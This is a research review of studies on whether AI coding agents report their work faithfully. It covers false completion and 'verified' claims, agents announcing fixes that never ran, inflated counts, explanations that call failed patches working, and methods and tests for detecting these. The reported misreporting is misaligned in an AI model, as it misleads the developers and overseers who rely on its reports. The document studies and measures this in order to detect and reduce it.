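| Recorded time | 12.7 min | 5.6 min | 32.3 min |

The time covers the agent's responses and the commands it ran. It excludes the pauses in which the user read, thought and typed, so it does not measure the user's effort.

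Some of this work would have been necessary anyway. The agent that had pushed to the wrong repository would have had to push to the right one even if it had reported honestly. In other cases the false claim created the work. An agent created four to-do files and reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14, when it had risen to 10. After the user asked about the jump, the agent recounted and corrected the project's status file through a pull request.

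Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions. Broken software could account for part of the difference, because the researchers did not match the two groups for how well the work was going. None of these figures can include the harm from false claims that nobody noticed.

### Completion reports in a benchmark

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other AI agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. The coding agents could try their work on a few sample cases before it was tested on hidden ones. The researchers audited the coding agents' final reports from two groups of tasks, one in which the coding agent built a new agent from scratch and one in which it tried to raise an existing agent's score.

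| | New agents | Improved agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final reports | 42 | 19 |
| Reports that claimed completion | 23 | 17 |
| Of these, contradicted by the records | 6 | 3 |
| Reports that admitted partial completion or failure | 19 | 2 |
| Of these, contradicted by the records | 0 | 0 |

The records therefore contradicted 9 of the 61 reports (15%), or 9 of the 40 that claimed completion (22.5%). They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted a shortfall, although with so few reports the underlying rate could still be as high as 13%. An agent that admits failure also makes fewer claims of success that could be false.

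Wang and colleagues counted a report only if it conflicted with the agent's recorded actions, the files it delivered or the feedback it had received. Failing the hidden tests was not enough. Only three of the 50 new agents scored above 50 out of 100 on those tests, so at least 20 of the 23 claims of completion described agents that scored 50 or less. Some of those claims had supporting evidence. Eleven of the new agents scored 90 or more on the sample cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden tests, so a report based on the sample scores would have been grounded but wrong.

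In four of the six contradicted reports on new agents, the agent said the code worked or that it had verified it, but the final version had never run. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output for both sample cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

Another detailed report described improvements that the agent had made but that were missing from the delivered program. The agent, which used GPT-5.5, listed changes including a safer way of writing files and better handling of an invisible marker that begins some text files. It had made both changes in its fourth round of work, but the version selected for delivery came from the third round, and the program in that version was identical to the one the agent had been given.

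In a further group of tasks, the researchers also checked statements by agents that the coding agents had modified. The coding agents delivered a modified agent in 33 runs, and 13 of these modified agents reported results that their own logs or files contradicted. Throughout the audit, AI tools proposed the labels and the researchers reviewed them.

### Checking a "verified" flag

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined a much narrower statement. Their coding agents repaired programs and could finish by marking the work as verified or unverified. Most tasks contained a deliberate obstacle, such as source files the agent could not change.

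The researchers' main experiment produced 5,674 "verified" flags. They found support for 37 and contradicted 17, leaving 5,620 unresolved. They calculate that the share of false flags could be anywhere from 0.3% to 99.35%, so they give no overall rate.

A follow-up with one model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, gives more usable figures. A reviewer looked for relevant validation after the last change to the source code, because a test run before that change cannot show whether it works. In 13 of 510 runs with an obstacle, the agent marked its work as verified without such validation. When the harness reminded the agent of the errors it had met, this happened in 5 of 510 runs. In some runs the agent then asked for help, and the researchers removed the obstacle and let it continue. By the end of those longer runs, the totals were 22 without reminders and 32 with them, a difference that chance could explain.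 On 149 tasks without an obstacle, the totals were 14 without reminders and 13 with them.

The reviewer was a single AI assistant that could see the study's overall results, so this was not an independent check. The low rates also include every run in which the agent didn't claim to have verified anything. In the main experiment, the same model marked its work as unverified in 96.5% of runs with a lasting obstacle, which left few "verified" flags that could be false.

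### Why the rates differ

| Study | What the researchers counted | What made it unsupported | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Work reports from real sessions | Any claim that the records contradicted or that went beyond them | 162 of 435 (37%) |
| Wang and colleagues | Final reports on benchmark tasks | A claim of completion that the records contradicted | 9 of 61 (15%) |
| Wang and colleagues | Modified agents | A contradicted statement in any of six test cases | 13 of 33 (39%) |
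| Chen and colleagues | Runs with an obstacle, without reminders | A "verified" flag without validation after the last change | 13 of 510 (3%) |

Much of the difference between these rates comes from how the studies count. Yang and colleagues include claims that go beyond the evidence, even if they might be true, whereas Wang and colleagues require a contradiction. A work report also contains several claims, and one unfaithful claim is enough to make the whole report count as unfaithful, while a run in the third study can be flagged only once. Even within the first study, the rate is 37% of reports but about 21% of claims.

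Researchers can also disagree about what an action establishes. One agent reported that installing a project's packages had created a particular file. The file was absent before the installation, the installation succeeded, and installing packages normally creates that file. Yang and colleagues accepted the claim, but their automated detector flagged it because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards. A stricter rule like the detector's would raise the measured rate of overreporting even if the agents behaved the same way.

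The models and tasks differ too. The logged sessions cover whatever developers asked for, the benchmark used five models on large and mostly unsuccessful projects, and the follow-up on "verified" flags used one model on repairs it often could not finish. No study has applied one counting rule to the same models across all these kinds of work, so the table does not show which agents report most honestly.

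A low error rate in final verdicts would not show that agents report only what they established. In one experiment in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026), all 122 verdicts were correct, but 16 responses misreported facts and another 11 exceeded their authorised scope.

### Reports were not compared by length or detail

Yang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues do not examine whether a report's length or specificity is related to its faithfulness. Their rates show that unsupported claims are common in some settings, but not that detail misleads anyone. Showing that would require knowing whether the detailed claims are the unsupported ones, and whether the detail makes readers more likely to believe them.

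Longer reports usually make more claims, so comparing long reports with short ones would not be enough. The reports Yang and colleagues used to test their detector averaged 5.8 claims that could be judged. If every report had that many claims and one in five were unfaithful at random, about 73% of reports would contain at least one unfaithful claim. The actual figure is 37%, so the unfaithful claims must be concentrated in a smaller share of reports. The 57 reports with three or more unfaithful claims, 13% of the sample, seem to contain at least two thirds of the total. Those reports may be the longest, describe the hardest tasks, or come from the least reliable agents.

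A better test would compare the share of unfaithful claims in long and short reports on similar tasks, and separately compare specific claims with vague ones. Even then, specific claims might look worse than they are because they are easier to disprove. One agent reported that it had updated seven places in a program to show a tooltip, but a check showed that one of the seven had only some supporting code and no tooltip. If the agent had written only that it had "improved the tooltips", its claim would have been hard to disprove.

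## How can a diagnosis be tested against the running program?

Comparing an agent's work report with the record of its work shows whether the agent did what it reported, but a truthful report can still contain a wrong diagnosis, as in the example of the nightly copy. Checking the diagnosis requires comparing it with how the program behaves. Researchers have started to do this for the explanations that agents write and the tests that agents rely on.

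### An exam about the bug

An explanation in English can't be checked by running it, as a repaired program can, so Pan, Kang and colleagues (2026) use multiple-choice questions in *ExplainBench*. They run the program to establish facts about a bug and its repair, write questions about those facts, and give the questions to a second language model together with the agent's explanation. The explanation scores well if the second model can answer the questions from it.

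The questions cover what the program should do and what the agent's patch (its change to the code) does, each at the level of the whole program and of a single function. Sina's *AI代码助手频繁"说谎"?* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, describes how the researchers build the questions.

For the whole program, they use a property-based test, which states a rule that should hold for every valid input. They confirm that the test fails on the buggy program and passes on the version the developers repaired. In the question about intended behaviour, the reader has to choose the hidden line that states the rule. In the question about the patch, the reader sees the complete test and has to choose its result before and after the patch, such as passing or stopping with an error on a particular line.

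For a single function, the researchers record the program's variables at each step, before and after the repair, and compare the recordings to find where the behaviour changes. The reader then has to choose the value that an expression should have at that point, or the value it has after the agent's patch. The questions for the missing day might look like this.

| | Intended behaviour | Effect of the patch |
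|---|---|---|
| Whole program | Which rule should the monthly report obey? | Does the test of that rule pass after the patch? |
| One function | Should the date check accept a sale on 31 March? | Does it accept that sale after the patch, or does the patch change nothing? |

The option that the patch changes nothing matters because agents do submit such patches. Sina describes one in which the agent Lingxi edited a method that never ran when the bug was reproduced. The edit could not have affected the bug, but Lingxi's explanation presented the problem as completely solved. An assistant that changed line 42 would make the same mistake if the monthly report took its dates from a database query instead.

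Every question also has the option "the explanation does not contain enough information". If an agent writes only "I fixed the date handling", the reader should choose this option for the question about line 42, which marks the explanation as vague. If the agent wrongly writes that line 42 now accepts the 31st, the reader will choose a wrong answer, which marks the explanation as false. On questions about the whole program's intended behaviour, explanations from an agent called trae-agent were vague far more often than false. The reader found too little information for 32% of these questions, chose a wrong answer for about 5%, and answered about 63% correctly.

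### What the exam scores mean

The exam covers 297 of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers dropped the rest for technical reasons, including 67 because recording the program's steps changed how it ran. They found no statistical sign that these exclusions biased the results. Five agents took the exam, and Sina gives both rates for three of them.

| Agent | Bugs repaired | Explanation score, from 0 to 1 |
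|---|---|---|
| trae-agent | 82% (1st of 5) | 0.558 (4th) |
| OpenHands | 73% (4th) | 0.597 (1st) |
| mini-SWE-agent | 59% (5th) | 0.435 (5th) |

The agent that repaired the most bugs thus didn't explain them best, although the one that repaired the fewest also explained them worst. Some of the differences in explanation come from the harness. According to a second Chinese news report, ITBear's *AI代码助手“说一套做一套”？* (2026), OpenHands has to submit a structured explanation when it finishes, while trae-agent's finishing command has no field for one. The instructions for mini-SWE-agent don't mention explanations. An agent may therefore score low because it wasn't asked for an explanation.

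OpenHands scored 0.723 on questions about the whole program's intended behaviour but only 0.353 on those about a single function's. ITBear reports averages of 0.62 and 0.38 across all five agents. The gap probably exaggerates how badly agents understand the code. A bug report usually describes what the program should do, so an agent can earn marks for the whole program by restating the report. The function questions concern the value of one expression, which a good explanation might omit. They are still closer to a diagnosis, which has to identify where and how the program goes wrong.

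Pan and colleagues found that explanations often present a wrong patch as correct. ITBear reports that this happened in 79.3% of failed repairs, but later in the article gives 73% for what seems to be the same figure. At either rate, if an agent repaired 73 of every 100 bugs, its explanations would wrongly describe the repair as working for about 20 of the other 27. Pan and colleagues also built an agent that audits explanations by running more tests.

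### A language model as the reader

The exam depends on the reader using only the explanation. Pan and colleagues chose a fairly weak model, GPT-5-mini, as the reader because a stronger one might work out the answers without the explanation. But the bugs come from well-known public projects, so even a weak model may remember some of the repairs. Giving the same model the questions without an explanation would show how many it could answer anyway, and the useful score would be the improvement over that baseline.

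A weak reader can also miss a conclusion that a programmer would draw at once, and the explanation then scores lower than it should. To test for this, two researchers answered 40 randomly chosen questions themselves, and a third settled their disagreements. Their answers agreed fairly well with the model's (Cohen's kappa of 0.7), although with only 40 questions the margin of error is roughly ±0.2.

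This agreement concerns the content of the explanations, and a programmer might understand an explanation without believing it. The exam therefore measures how much correct information an explanation contains, not whether programmers trust it or whether a longer one would persuade more people.

It doesn't measure grounding either. An agent that guessed the right value for an expression gets the same mark as one that printed the value in a debugger. The score is the share of correct answers, so a vague explanation lowers it as much as a false one. Suppose a repair has failed. An agent that writes "I could not confirm that this works" gives the reader too little information to answer, while one that writes "the report is now complete" leads the reader to a wrong answer. Both get zero for the question, but a programmer would much rather have the honest explanation. Deducting marks for wrong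 answers would give the honest explanation a higher score than the misleading one.

### Explanations that a computer can run

Another approach is to write the explanation as code. *AutoCodeSherpa* (2025) describes a bug through three conditions, on the program's input, internal state and output. For the missing-day bug, the input condition would be that the month has a sale on its last day. The internal condition would be that the date check rejects a sale from that month, and the output condition would be that the report's total is too low.

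The input and output conditions together make a property-based test. The researchers count them as correct if that test fails on the buggy program and passes on the repaired one, so no reader has to interpret anything. But they only describe the symptom. They would be the same whether the shop lost the 31st in the date function, a database query or the nightly copy. The diagnosis is in the internal condition, which has to be true at a particular point in the code.

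A diagnosis is meant to help people repair the program, so researchers can also score it by whether it does. *AutoCodeSherpa* includes an experiment in which other agents receive its explanations before they try to fix the bug. Researchers then don't have to judge the prose, because they can check whether the repaired program passes the developers' tests.

A count of successful repairs would still be misleading on its own, because an agent may succeed despite the explanation, as many did when Wu and colleagues gave them wrong suggestions. A fair experiment would compare repairs made with the explanation, with no explanation, and with a wrong explanation of the same length and specificity. If the wrong explanation helped as much as the real one, the agent must be learning something other than the cause of the bug, such as the name of the right file.

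### Questioning a repair tool about a changed bug

*Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* presents MetaReJ, a method that automatically tests a diagnosis by asking what would happen if the code were slightly different. It looks for contradictions in the repair tool's answers, so it needs neither the correct repair nor an outside judge.

MetaReJ starts by rewriting the buggy program in many ways. Some rewrites keep the program's behaviour, including the bug, while others make the program go wrong in a different way. MetaReJ confirms which kind each rewrite is by running the available tests. A rewrite that keeps the bug should fail the same tests as the original, and one that changes the behaviour should fail different tests. MetaReJ then selects five rewrites of each kind.

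The tool under examination receives its original patch and explains how to fix each rewritten program. It then answers whether each new explanation also applies to the original program. The answer should be yes if the rewrite kept the bug and no if it changed the bug. The violation score is the share of answers that break this rule, with "not sure" counting as half a violation. MetaReJ flags the original explanation as incorrect if the score is above 0.5.

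In the invented case, one rewrite might replace "on or after the start and before the end" with the equivalent "not before the start and not on or after the end". Another might also exclude the start date, so that the report loses the first of the month as well. An assistant that understood the fault should recognise the explanation for the first rewrite as relevant to the original program and reject one that blames the start date.

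In a real example from a Java library, a function returned a piece of text without checking whether it existed. The repair tool ThinkRepair wrongly identified returning the text as the mistake, and its patch was incorrect despite passing all the available tests. When questioned about a rewrite that kept the bug, ThinkRepair answered that its new explanation did not apply to the original function, but that its explanation of a different bug did. Another tool, ReInFix, had explained the bug correctly and gave the expected answers to both questions.

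To evaluate the method, the researchers had two annotators label 1,756 explanations from three repair tools. A third joined when the first two disagreed or were unsure. The annotators judged 69.3% of the explanations incorrect.

| Repair tool | Explanations that were incorrect | Incorrect explanations that MetaReJ flagged | Flagged explanations that were incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkRepair | 87.5% | 72% | 96% |
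| ReInFix | 57.1% | 50% | 88% |
| MORepair | 70.7% | 70% | 91% |

Most of these explanations were wrong, which makes high scores in the last column easier to reach. Flagging every ThinkRepair explanation would have been right 87.5% of the time. The Matthews correlation coefficient allows for this imbalance. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect detection, and MetaReJ scored between 0.34 and 0.43. The other methods the researchers tried, such as asking the same question repeatedly and comparing the answers, did much worse.

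An explanation that survives the questioning may still be wrong. From the published rates, we calculate that 42% of the ReInFix explanations that MetaReJ did not flag were incorrect, as were about 72% of the ThinkRepair ones. The method is more reliable when it flags an explanation than when it does not.

ThinkRepair and MORepair used CodeLlama 13B and ReInFix used GPT-4o, both of which are old models. If a current assistant gave only 20 wrong explanations in 100, and MetaReJ worked as well on its explanations as on ReInFix's, MetaReJ would flag about 17 explanations. Ten of those explanations would be wrong, so about four in ten flags would be false alarms. Each check takes roughly 30,000 tokens (the units of text that models process).

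Detection got worse for all three tools when Claude Opus 4.5 judged contradictions in place of the tool being examined. The researchers take this as support for letting a tool judge its own contradictions. They also acknowledge that the method can fail when a model defends a mistake consistently. An assistant could correctly answer every question about how line 42 treats the last day, and MetaReJ would find no contradiction even if the monthly report never called the function containing that line.

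Models also have trouble judging code by reading it. Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten coding agents and found that they were right 53% of the time when judging whether an implementation was correct. Agents usually run tests instead, so the value of their diagnoses depends partly on what those tests can detect.

### What a passing test proves

A passing test is evidence that a bug is gone only if the bug would have made the test fail. The bug in the invented case would not have made its tests fail. A discriminating test fails on the buggy program and passes on a correctly repaired one.

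Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, measure how many of an agent's tests have this property. Their software captures every check the agent runs after its first edit to the program, along with the state of the code at that moment. It then separates the test from the repair and reruns the test on three versions of the program: the original buggy code, the agent's repair at that moment, and the developers' eventual repair. The separation keeps the agent's edits out of the other two versions.

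Suppose the monthly report does call the function at line 42, with 31 March as its end date. Other reports call the same function with the first day of the next month, so the correct repair is to make the monthly report pass 1 April, without changing line 42. The agent has instead changed line 42 to include the end date. Four possible tests would give these results.

| Test | Buggy code | Agent's repair | Correct repair |
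|---|---|---|---|
| The March report produces a total | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The March report includes a noon sale on 31 March | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The date function includes its end date | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Another report, with an end date of 1 April, excludes sales on 1 April | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Only the test of the noon sale distinguishes a correct repair from an incorrect one. The test that the report produces a total would pass with or without the bug. The test that the function includes its end date gives a different result after the agent's edit, but it would fail on the correct repair, so it shows only that the code now does what the agent thought it should do.

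A test can also pass on both the buggy code and the agent's repair but fail on a correct repair. This would happen if the agent copied the report's old total into the test as the expected answer and its repair changed nothing. Xu and Wu call such tests misleading because a correct repair would appear to break them.

Even the discriminating test passes on the agent's repair, although that repair has broken another report, which only the last test in the table detects. It also checks only some of the assistant's five claims. Changing line 42 brings back the noon sale, so the monthly report must call the function containing that line. The noon sale was missing from the buggy report, which a time-zone error affecting only late-evening sales would not explain. But the test cannot show whether the last release introduced the fault, because the result would be the same if line 42 had been that way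 for four years.

### The experiment on 110 bugs

Xu and Wu applied their method to 643 repair attempts by the model gpt-5.6-sol on 110 bugs, half of them from SWE-bench Verified. The attempts included 3,730 checks. Of these, 2,548 had passed, gave the same result when repeated, and could run on all three versions. 46% of those 2,548 checks also passed on the buggy code, so they provided no evidence that the bug was gone.

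The other 54% failed on the buggy code, but some of those tests also failed on the developers' repair, such as the test that the date function includes its end date. Therefore, at most 54% of the tests distinguish the buggy code from the repair.

Most attempts contain several checks, and one informative check may be enough. When Xu and Wu did not intervene, the agent finished with only uninformative passes in 23.8% of attempts. Those repairs may still have been correct, despite the poor testing. The agent may also have observed the bug before its first edit, a stage the figures don't cover.

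Xu and Wu then tried to improve the agent's testing. In one group of attempts, the harness ran each passing test on the buggy code and told the agent the result. In another group, it only reminded the agent to consider the quality of its evidence. Compared with the reminder, reporting the result cut the share of attempts that ended with only uninformative passes by 7.8 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 12.9) and raised the amount of informative evidence by 7.4 points.

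These effects are smaller than the 10 points that Xu and Wu had decided in advance would matter in practice, and the repair success rate did not detectably change. The reminder alone produced about a third of the total improvement. These figures imply that uninformative endings fell from about 24% of attempts to about 20% with the reminder and 12% with the test results.

The result depended on the model and the harness. With gpt-5.6-terra, the reminder alone produced a 7.5-point reduction, and adding the test results had no detectable further effect. When the harness made gpt-5.6-sol plan, carry out and then verify its repair, only 8.3% of attempts ended with uninformative passes, even without feedback.

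The full three-way comparison is possible only in research, because in everyday work nobody has the correct repair yet. The buggy version is always available, though, and running the agent's new test on it took a median of 11 seconds per attempt in this experiment. A programmer can run this check by undoing the repair, keeping the new test and confirming that it fails.

### Tests with the same mistake as the program

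Running a test on the old code won't reveal every bad test. An agent that has misunderstood the task may write the same mistake into both the program and the test, so the test passes even though the program is wrong. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, found many such cases in finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how structures bend, stretch and vibrate by dividing them into small pieces.

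The researchers examined 249 attempts in which agents could run and revise their code but still submitted a program that failed an independent evaluation. Language models sorted the failures into categories that the researchers had developed through manual review, and an attempt could belong to more than one. In 73.1% of attempts, the agent's tests did not cover enough of the task. In 70.3%, the agent relied on generic consistency checks, and in 28.5%, the tests shared an error with the program.

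A generic check on the monthly report might confirm that the total is never negative and equals the sum of the daily figures. Both conditions would hold even if the report left out a day. An agent that makes the same mistake as the code might assume that the shop's month ends on the 30th and write a test that expects the same wrong total.

All 249 attempts in the study were failures, so we can't use it to estimate how often agents' tests share the program's mistakes in general. The agents were also writing new programs from a specification, whereas an agent repairing a bug can at least compare its test with the faulty behaviour in the report. In the missing-day case, any test that expects March to stop at the 30th contradicts the complaint.

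One remedy is to have a separate agent write the tests. Hamdi and colleagues paired a coding agent with a testing agent and estimated how often three independent attempts at a task would all succeed. The estimate was 88.8% for the pair, compared with at most 78.8% for any combination of model and harness without a separate tester. They describe this part of the study as exploratory.

Writing programs and writing tests also seem to be somewhat different skills. In a separate comparison, models wrote tests without being able to run anything. A test was successful if it accepted a correct program and rejected deliberately faulty ones. The model that wrote the best programs produced successful tests 49.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the best test writer.

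### When running the code pays off

If so many tests are uninformative, agents might repair bugs almost as well without running any. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Run or Not to Run*, using three agents and 200 SWE-bench bugs. Each agent tried every bug under five sets of rules, ranging from no test runs to unlimited runs, for 3,000 attempts in total.

For the two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, unlimited test runs raised the success rate by only 1.25 percentage points, a difference that chance could explain. Claude Code, for example, repaired 64% of the bugs with unlimited runs and 63% without running tests, but used 56% fewer tokens and took 48% less time when it ran no tests. These agents found the right file more than 95% of the time from reading alone, and more than half of their repairs took a single edit.

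The bugs come from public projects, so the commercial models may have been trained on some of the repairs. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with an older open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which finished training before SWE-bench Verified appeared. It repaired 10% of the bugs with or without test runs. This is only weak support, because a model that repairs so few bugs may be unable to use the test results. The commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are also no longer current.

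In the study, 81% to 100% of the commercial agents' repairs that failed the official tests had passed the agents' own checks. Suppose an agent repairs 64% of bugs and all its successful repairs pass its own checks. Even at the lowest figure, 81%, learning from a work report that a repair passed those checks would raise the chance that it is correct only from 64% to 69%.

For the weaker open model, only 11% of failed repairs had passed its own checks. On the same assumption, a pass would raise the chance of a correct repair from 10% to about 50%. A pass can therefore be stronger evidence from a weak agent than from a strong one, although the strong agent's repair is still more likely to be correct. A strong agent has usually fixed every mistake its own tests can detect, so its remaining mistakes are the ones those tests miss.

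Lin and colleagues found that running the program did help, but mainly with particular bugs, and they leave open how an agent should recognise them. One sensible rule would be to run the program when two plausible causes would produce different results, as a faulty date check and a time-zone error would for the noon sales.

A missed mistake also does more damage when later work depends on it. Gupta gave agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the one before. The agents completed 95% of requests when they received them one at a time, but only 51% in chains. A request that built on a missed mistake failed about twice as often, and the agents rarely found the mistake later. Telling an agent "that's wrong" after a failed request and giving it one chance to repair its work raised completion from 51% to 59%. In the shop, the next request might be for an annual report that adds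 up the monthly totals. If each total still left out a day, the report would leave out twelve days of sales.

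## How could an explanation show which claims were checked?

A programmer reading a work report usually can't tell whether the assistant tested a claim, glanced at a file or checked nothing. For each claim, an explanation could state what the assistant observed, which version of the program it was using, what the conditions were, and what it is still inferring.

### The missing day as a table

The assistant's reply about the missing day made five claims. With these entries added, it would look like this.

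| Claim | What the assistant observed | Version and conditions | What it still infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 42 excludes the upper bound | The text of line 42 | The file before the repair | Whether excluding it is a mistake |
| The monthly report runs this code | A search for "month" found a function that looked right | The code before the repair, without running the report | That the report calls this function |
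| Time zones are not involved | No time-zone conversion in the file it opened | One file, before the repair | That no other file converts times |
| The last release introduced the bug | Nothing | None | The whole claim |
| The tests now pass | The tests ran and passed | The code after the repair, with no test of a month's last day | That the report now includes the last day |

The original reply stated the fact about line 42 and the guess about the release with equal confidence, but the table separates them. The last row may help most, because its claim is true but establishes little, and readers can tell that only from the conditions.

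The version can matter just as much. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent told the user that a pull request already contained its latest fix, but the project had merged that request more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix.

Yang and colleagues propose that every claim of success come with this information, which doesn't always need a table. The agent that tested a plugin with a mock client could have reported that test and added, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked." Yang and colleagues have not tested whether such reports would change readers' decisions.

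The extra entries take time to read. This table is more than twice as long as the reply, and participants in the code-review experiment with the longest explanations probably left much of the text unread. Yang and colleagues suggest concentrating on the claims that determine what people accept, merge, deploy or build on. Someone about to ship the repair needs the second and fifth rows, while someone thinking of undoing the last release needs the fourth.

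### When the model fills in the entries

A model can fill in such a table as easily as it writes prose, including the column for what it observed. Rocchia (2026) tested a similar record in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*. The model gpt-5.6-sol read 100 synthetic logs in which an agent sends a broad query, the tool accepts it, and no result comes back. Each log ends with a question that only the missing result could answer. The model had to answer the question and attach a structured record with a section that either listed unresolved items or declared there were none.

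In 71 of the 100 records, the model wrote that nothing remained open. A second run gave 70. The model could detect the missing data, since it did so in all 110 logs on which Rocchia asked about it directly.

Rocchia paired each log with a twin in which the result did come back, and with these twins the model wrote that nothing was open in 99 of 100 records. If half of the logs a reader sees have a missing result, a statement that nothing is open lowers the chance of a gap only from 50% to 42%. A listed item would be much stronger evidence of a gap, because 29 records listed one when the result was missing and only one did when it wasn't.

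The record also revealed nothing that the answer had left out. In the second run, all 30 records that stated the gap accompanied answers that mentioned it, and none accompanied the 70 answers that omitted it. This comparison was exploratory, the study covers one model and one scenario, and a second model coded the texts. The study also used the record format of a tool that Rocchia wrote.

Every record had the correct format, so checking the format would not have caught the false declarations. Rocchia suggests comparing such declarations with the log or marking them as self-declared. The comparison would be easy in this case, because a simple program can detect a query that has no result. Lei and Lei (2026) found a similar problem in a much smaller study, *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*. They checked ten fixes that an agent on their own platform had announced as passing and could not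 confirm four of them in the stated file.

### What a harness record leaves open

A record from the harness is harder to fake, because the harness writes it as each command runs. For the missing-day bug, it could show which commands the assistant ran, on which version of the code, and what they output. But it can't show whether a result supports the claim beside it.

Gao describes a clear example in the November 2026 study of how agents interpret passing checks. Django, a Python web framework, sends the output of its commands through a wrapper. Calling the wrapper's flush method should push any waiting text to the underlying output, but because of a bug it didn't. The project's test writes some text, calls flush, writes more text, and then checks whether the underlying output was flushed at any point. An agent using the model Qwen3-Coder added a flush to every write but left the flush method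 broken, and the writes alone made the test pass.

A harness record of that test would be entirely accurate. The test is discriminating, but it passed on both the faulty repair and a sound one by another model. Gao told the two repairs apart by clearing the record of flushes after a write and then calling the flush method. The faulty repair also crashed on outputs that accept text but have no flush method, though these had worked before the repair.

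In another Django case, an agent's edit broke code that the test runner needed, so neither of the two requested tests started. The agent still claimed a fix. A display therefore needs a "did not run" entry, separate from "passed" and "failed".

A successful repair doesn't confirm the explanation that came with it. A model used AI-written notes to repair a bug in a C++ JSON library, and the repair passed all 32 of Gao's checks. According to the notes, a function returned the wrong position. When Gao replayed the original code, that position was right in all 32 cases, but the contents of the array were wrong in 12.

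Gao analysed many of these cases after seeing the repairs, and the agents used two fairly small open models. The cases show how a passing check can mislead, but they don't establish how often this happens.

Models can also misread a record they are given. In the experiment where all 122 verdicts were correct, only 95 of the 128 responses Gao requested got both the facts and the scope of the check right. An assistant that summarises the harness record can therefore bring back the problem the record was meant to solve.

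*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends treating a repair that passes its tests as a hypothesis, which is stronger when the tests would reject a wider range of plausible mistakes. A harness can partly show this range by also running each new test on the old code, as Xu and Wu's harness did. If a display showed both results, a reader would see that the tests in the missing-day reply had also passed before the repair.

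### Explanations taken from the running program

Another approach is to build the explanation from observations from the start. Andrew Ko and Brad Myers did this with the Whyline, which they introduced in 2004 for a teaching language called Alice and later adapted for Java. The tool records a run of the program. The programmer picks something in the output, or something missing from it, and chooses a "why did" or "why didn't" question from a menu. It then traces the recorded events that led to the output, or finds the condition that kept a piece of code from running. In Ko and Myers's first small study, the Whyline cut debugging time by a factor of nearly eight.

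If the programmer asked why the 31st was missing, such a tool could point to the comparison on line 42 or show that the report never reached that line. It could not show that the last release introduced the fault, because a recording of one run contains no version history. The programmer would also still have to decide which recorded event was the mistake.

AutoSD, the 2023 system whose explanations programmers judged in an experiment, brought a language model into this process. The model generates a hypothesis, a prediction of what a debugger would show if the hypothesis were true, and a debugger command to test it. A real debugger runs the command, and the model then generates a conclusion about whether the result supports the hypothesis. The reader can see each step, but the model's conclusion can be wrong even though the result comes from the program.

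*AutoCodeSherpa* checks much more of the explanation by running code. One agent writes a test that generates many inputs meant to trigger the bug. The agent has to revise the test if some of those inputs fail for an unrelated reason or don't fail at all. Another agent then proposes conditions on the program's internal state at particular lines. The tool keeps a condition only if it is true for every sampled input that triggers the bug and false in tests unrelated to the bug. The agent has up to five attempts to revise each condition.

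With GPT-5-mini, the tool produced a test for 433 of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Of those tests, 73% described both the triggering input and the symptom correctly, up from 52% of the first drafts. With DeepSeek-V3.2, only 39% of the first drafts were correct, but 72% of the final tests were, partly because the tool discarded more of them. That left only 295 bugs with a test. A tool that shows only explanations that hold up when run will sometimes show none, which is more informative to the reader than a confident guess.

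The researchers also ran the tests on 396 repairs by another agent, of which 245 were wrong. The tests rejected 105 of the wrong repairs, while the better of two existing tools rejected 47. The tests also rejected 19 of the 151 correct repairs, so a rejected repair was wrong 85% of the time. A repair that passed was correct 49% of the time, only somewhat better than the 38% for all repairs. For 53 of the 140 wrong repairs that passed, the test checked only that an error had gone away.

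The internal conditions come closest to a diagnosis. The tool found at least one for 289 of the bugs, and 80% of all the conditions were correct. But a condition can hold whenever the bug occurs without identifying the cause. For example, Django has two functions called `urlize`, one of which only calls the other. When the bug was in the called function, AutoCodeSherpa described the caller. In the shop's program, it might describe a function that only passes the dates on to line 42.

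Other agents seem to benefit from these explanations. Agentless produced repairs that passed the developers' test 47% of the time with the explanations and 29% without them. However, Agentless was told that the explanation came from "a trustworthy process", and no comparison group received a wrong explanation with the same introduction. Each explanation cost about a dollar per bug to produce.

### Checks by a second agent

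AutoCodeSherpa writes its own explanation, but a second agent can instead check an existing one. Pan and colleagues built an audit agent that runs additional tests to validate an agent's explanation and then revises it. They report that it improved the explanations of every agent they evaluated, but a higher score on their exam doesn't show that readers could tell which claims the auditor had tested. A model also writes the revised explanation, so readers would still need to see the new tests and their results.

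An auditor that has read all of the first agent's reasoning may repeat its mistakes. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) compared the tests an agent wrote for its own programs with tests written by a verifier that started afresh from the specification. The researchers planted 46 faults in three small services. The fresh verifier's tests caught more of them than the original agent's did (p = 0.006 after correction for multiple comparisons), though the verifier occasionally wrote a test that expected the wrong result. A verifier model from a different provider did not catch more. The experiment concerned new programs, so it is only indirect evidence about diagnoses.

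Sion and April also propose a report, similar to the claim table, that would mark each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified, and list the evidence and anything the verifier had not covered. In their example, a payment system creates two transactions when a customer retries after a timeout, and the report lists simultaneous retries on several servers as untested. They did not produce any such reports in their study.

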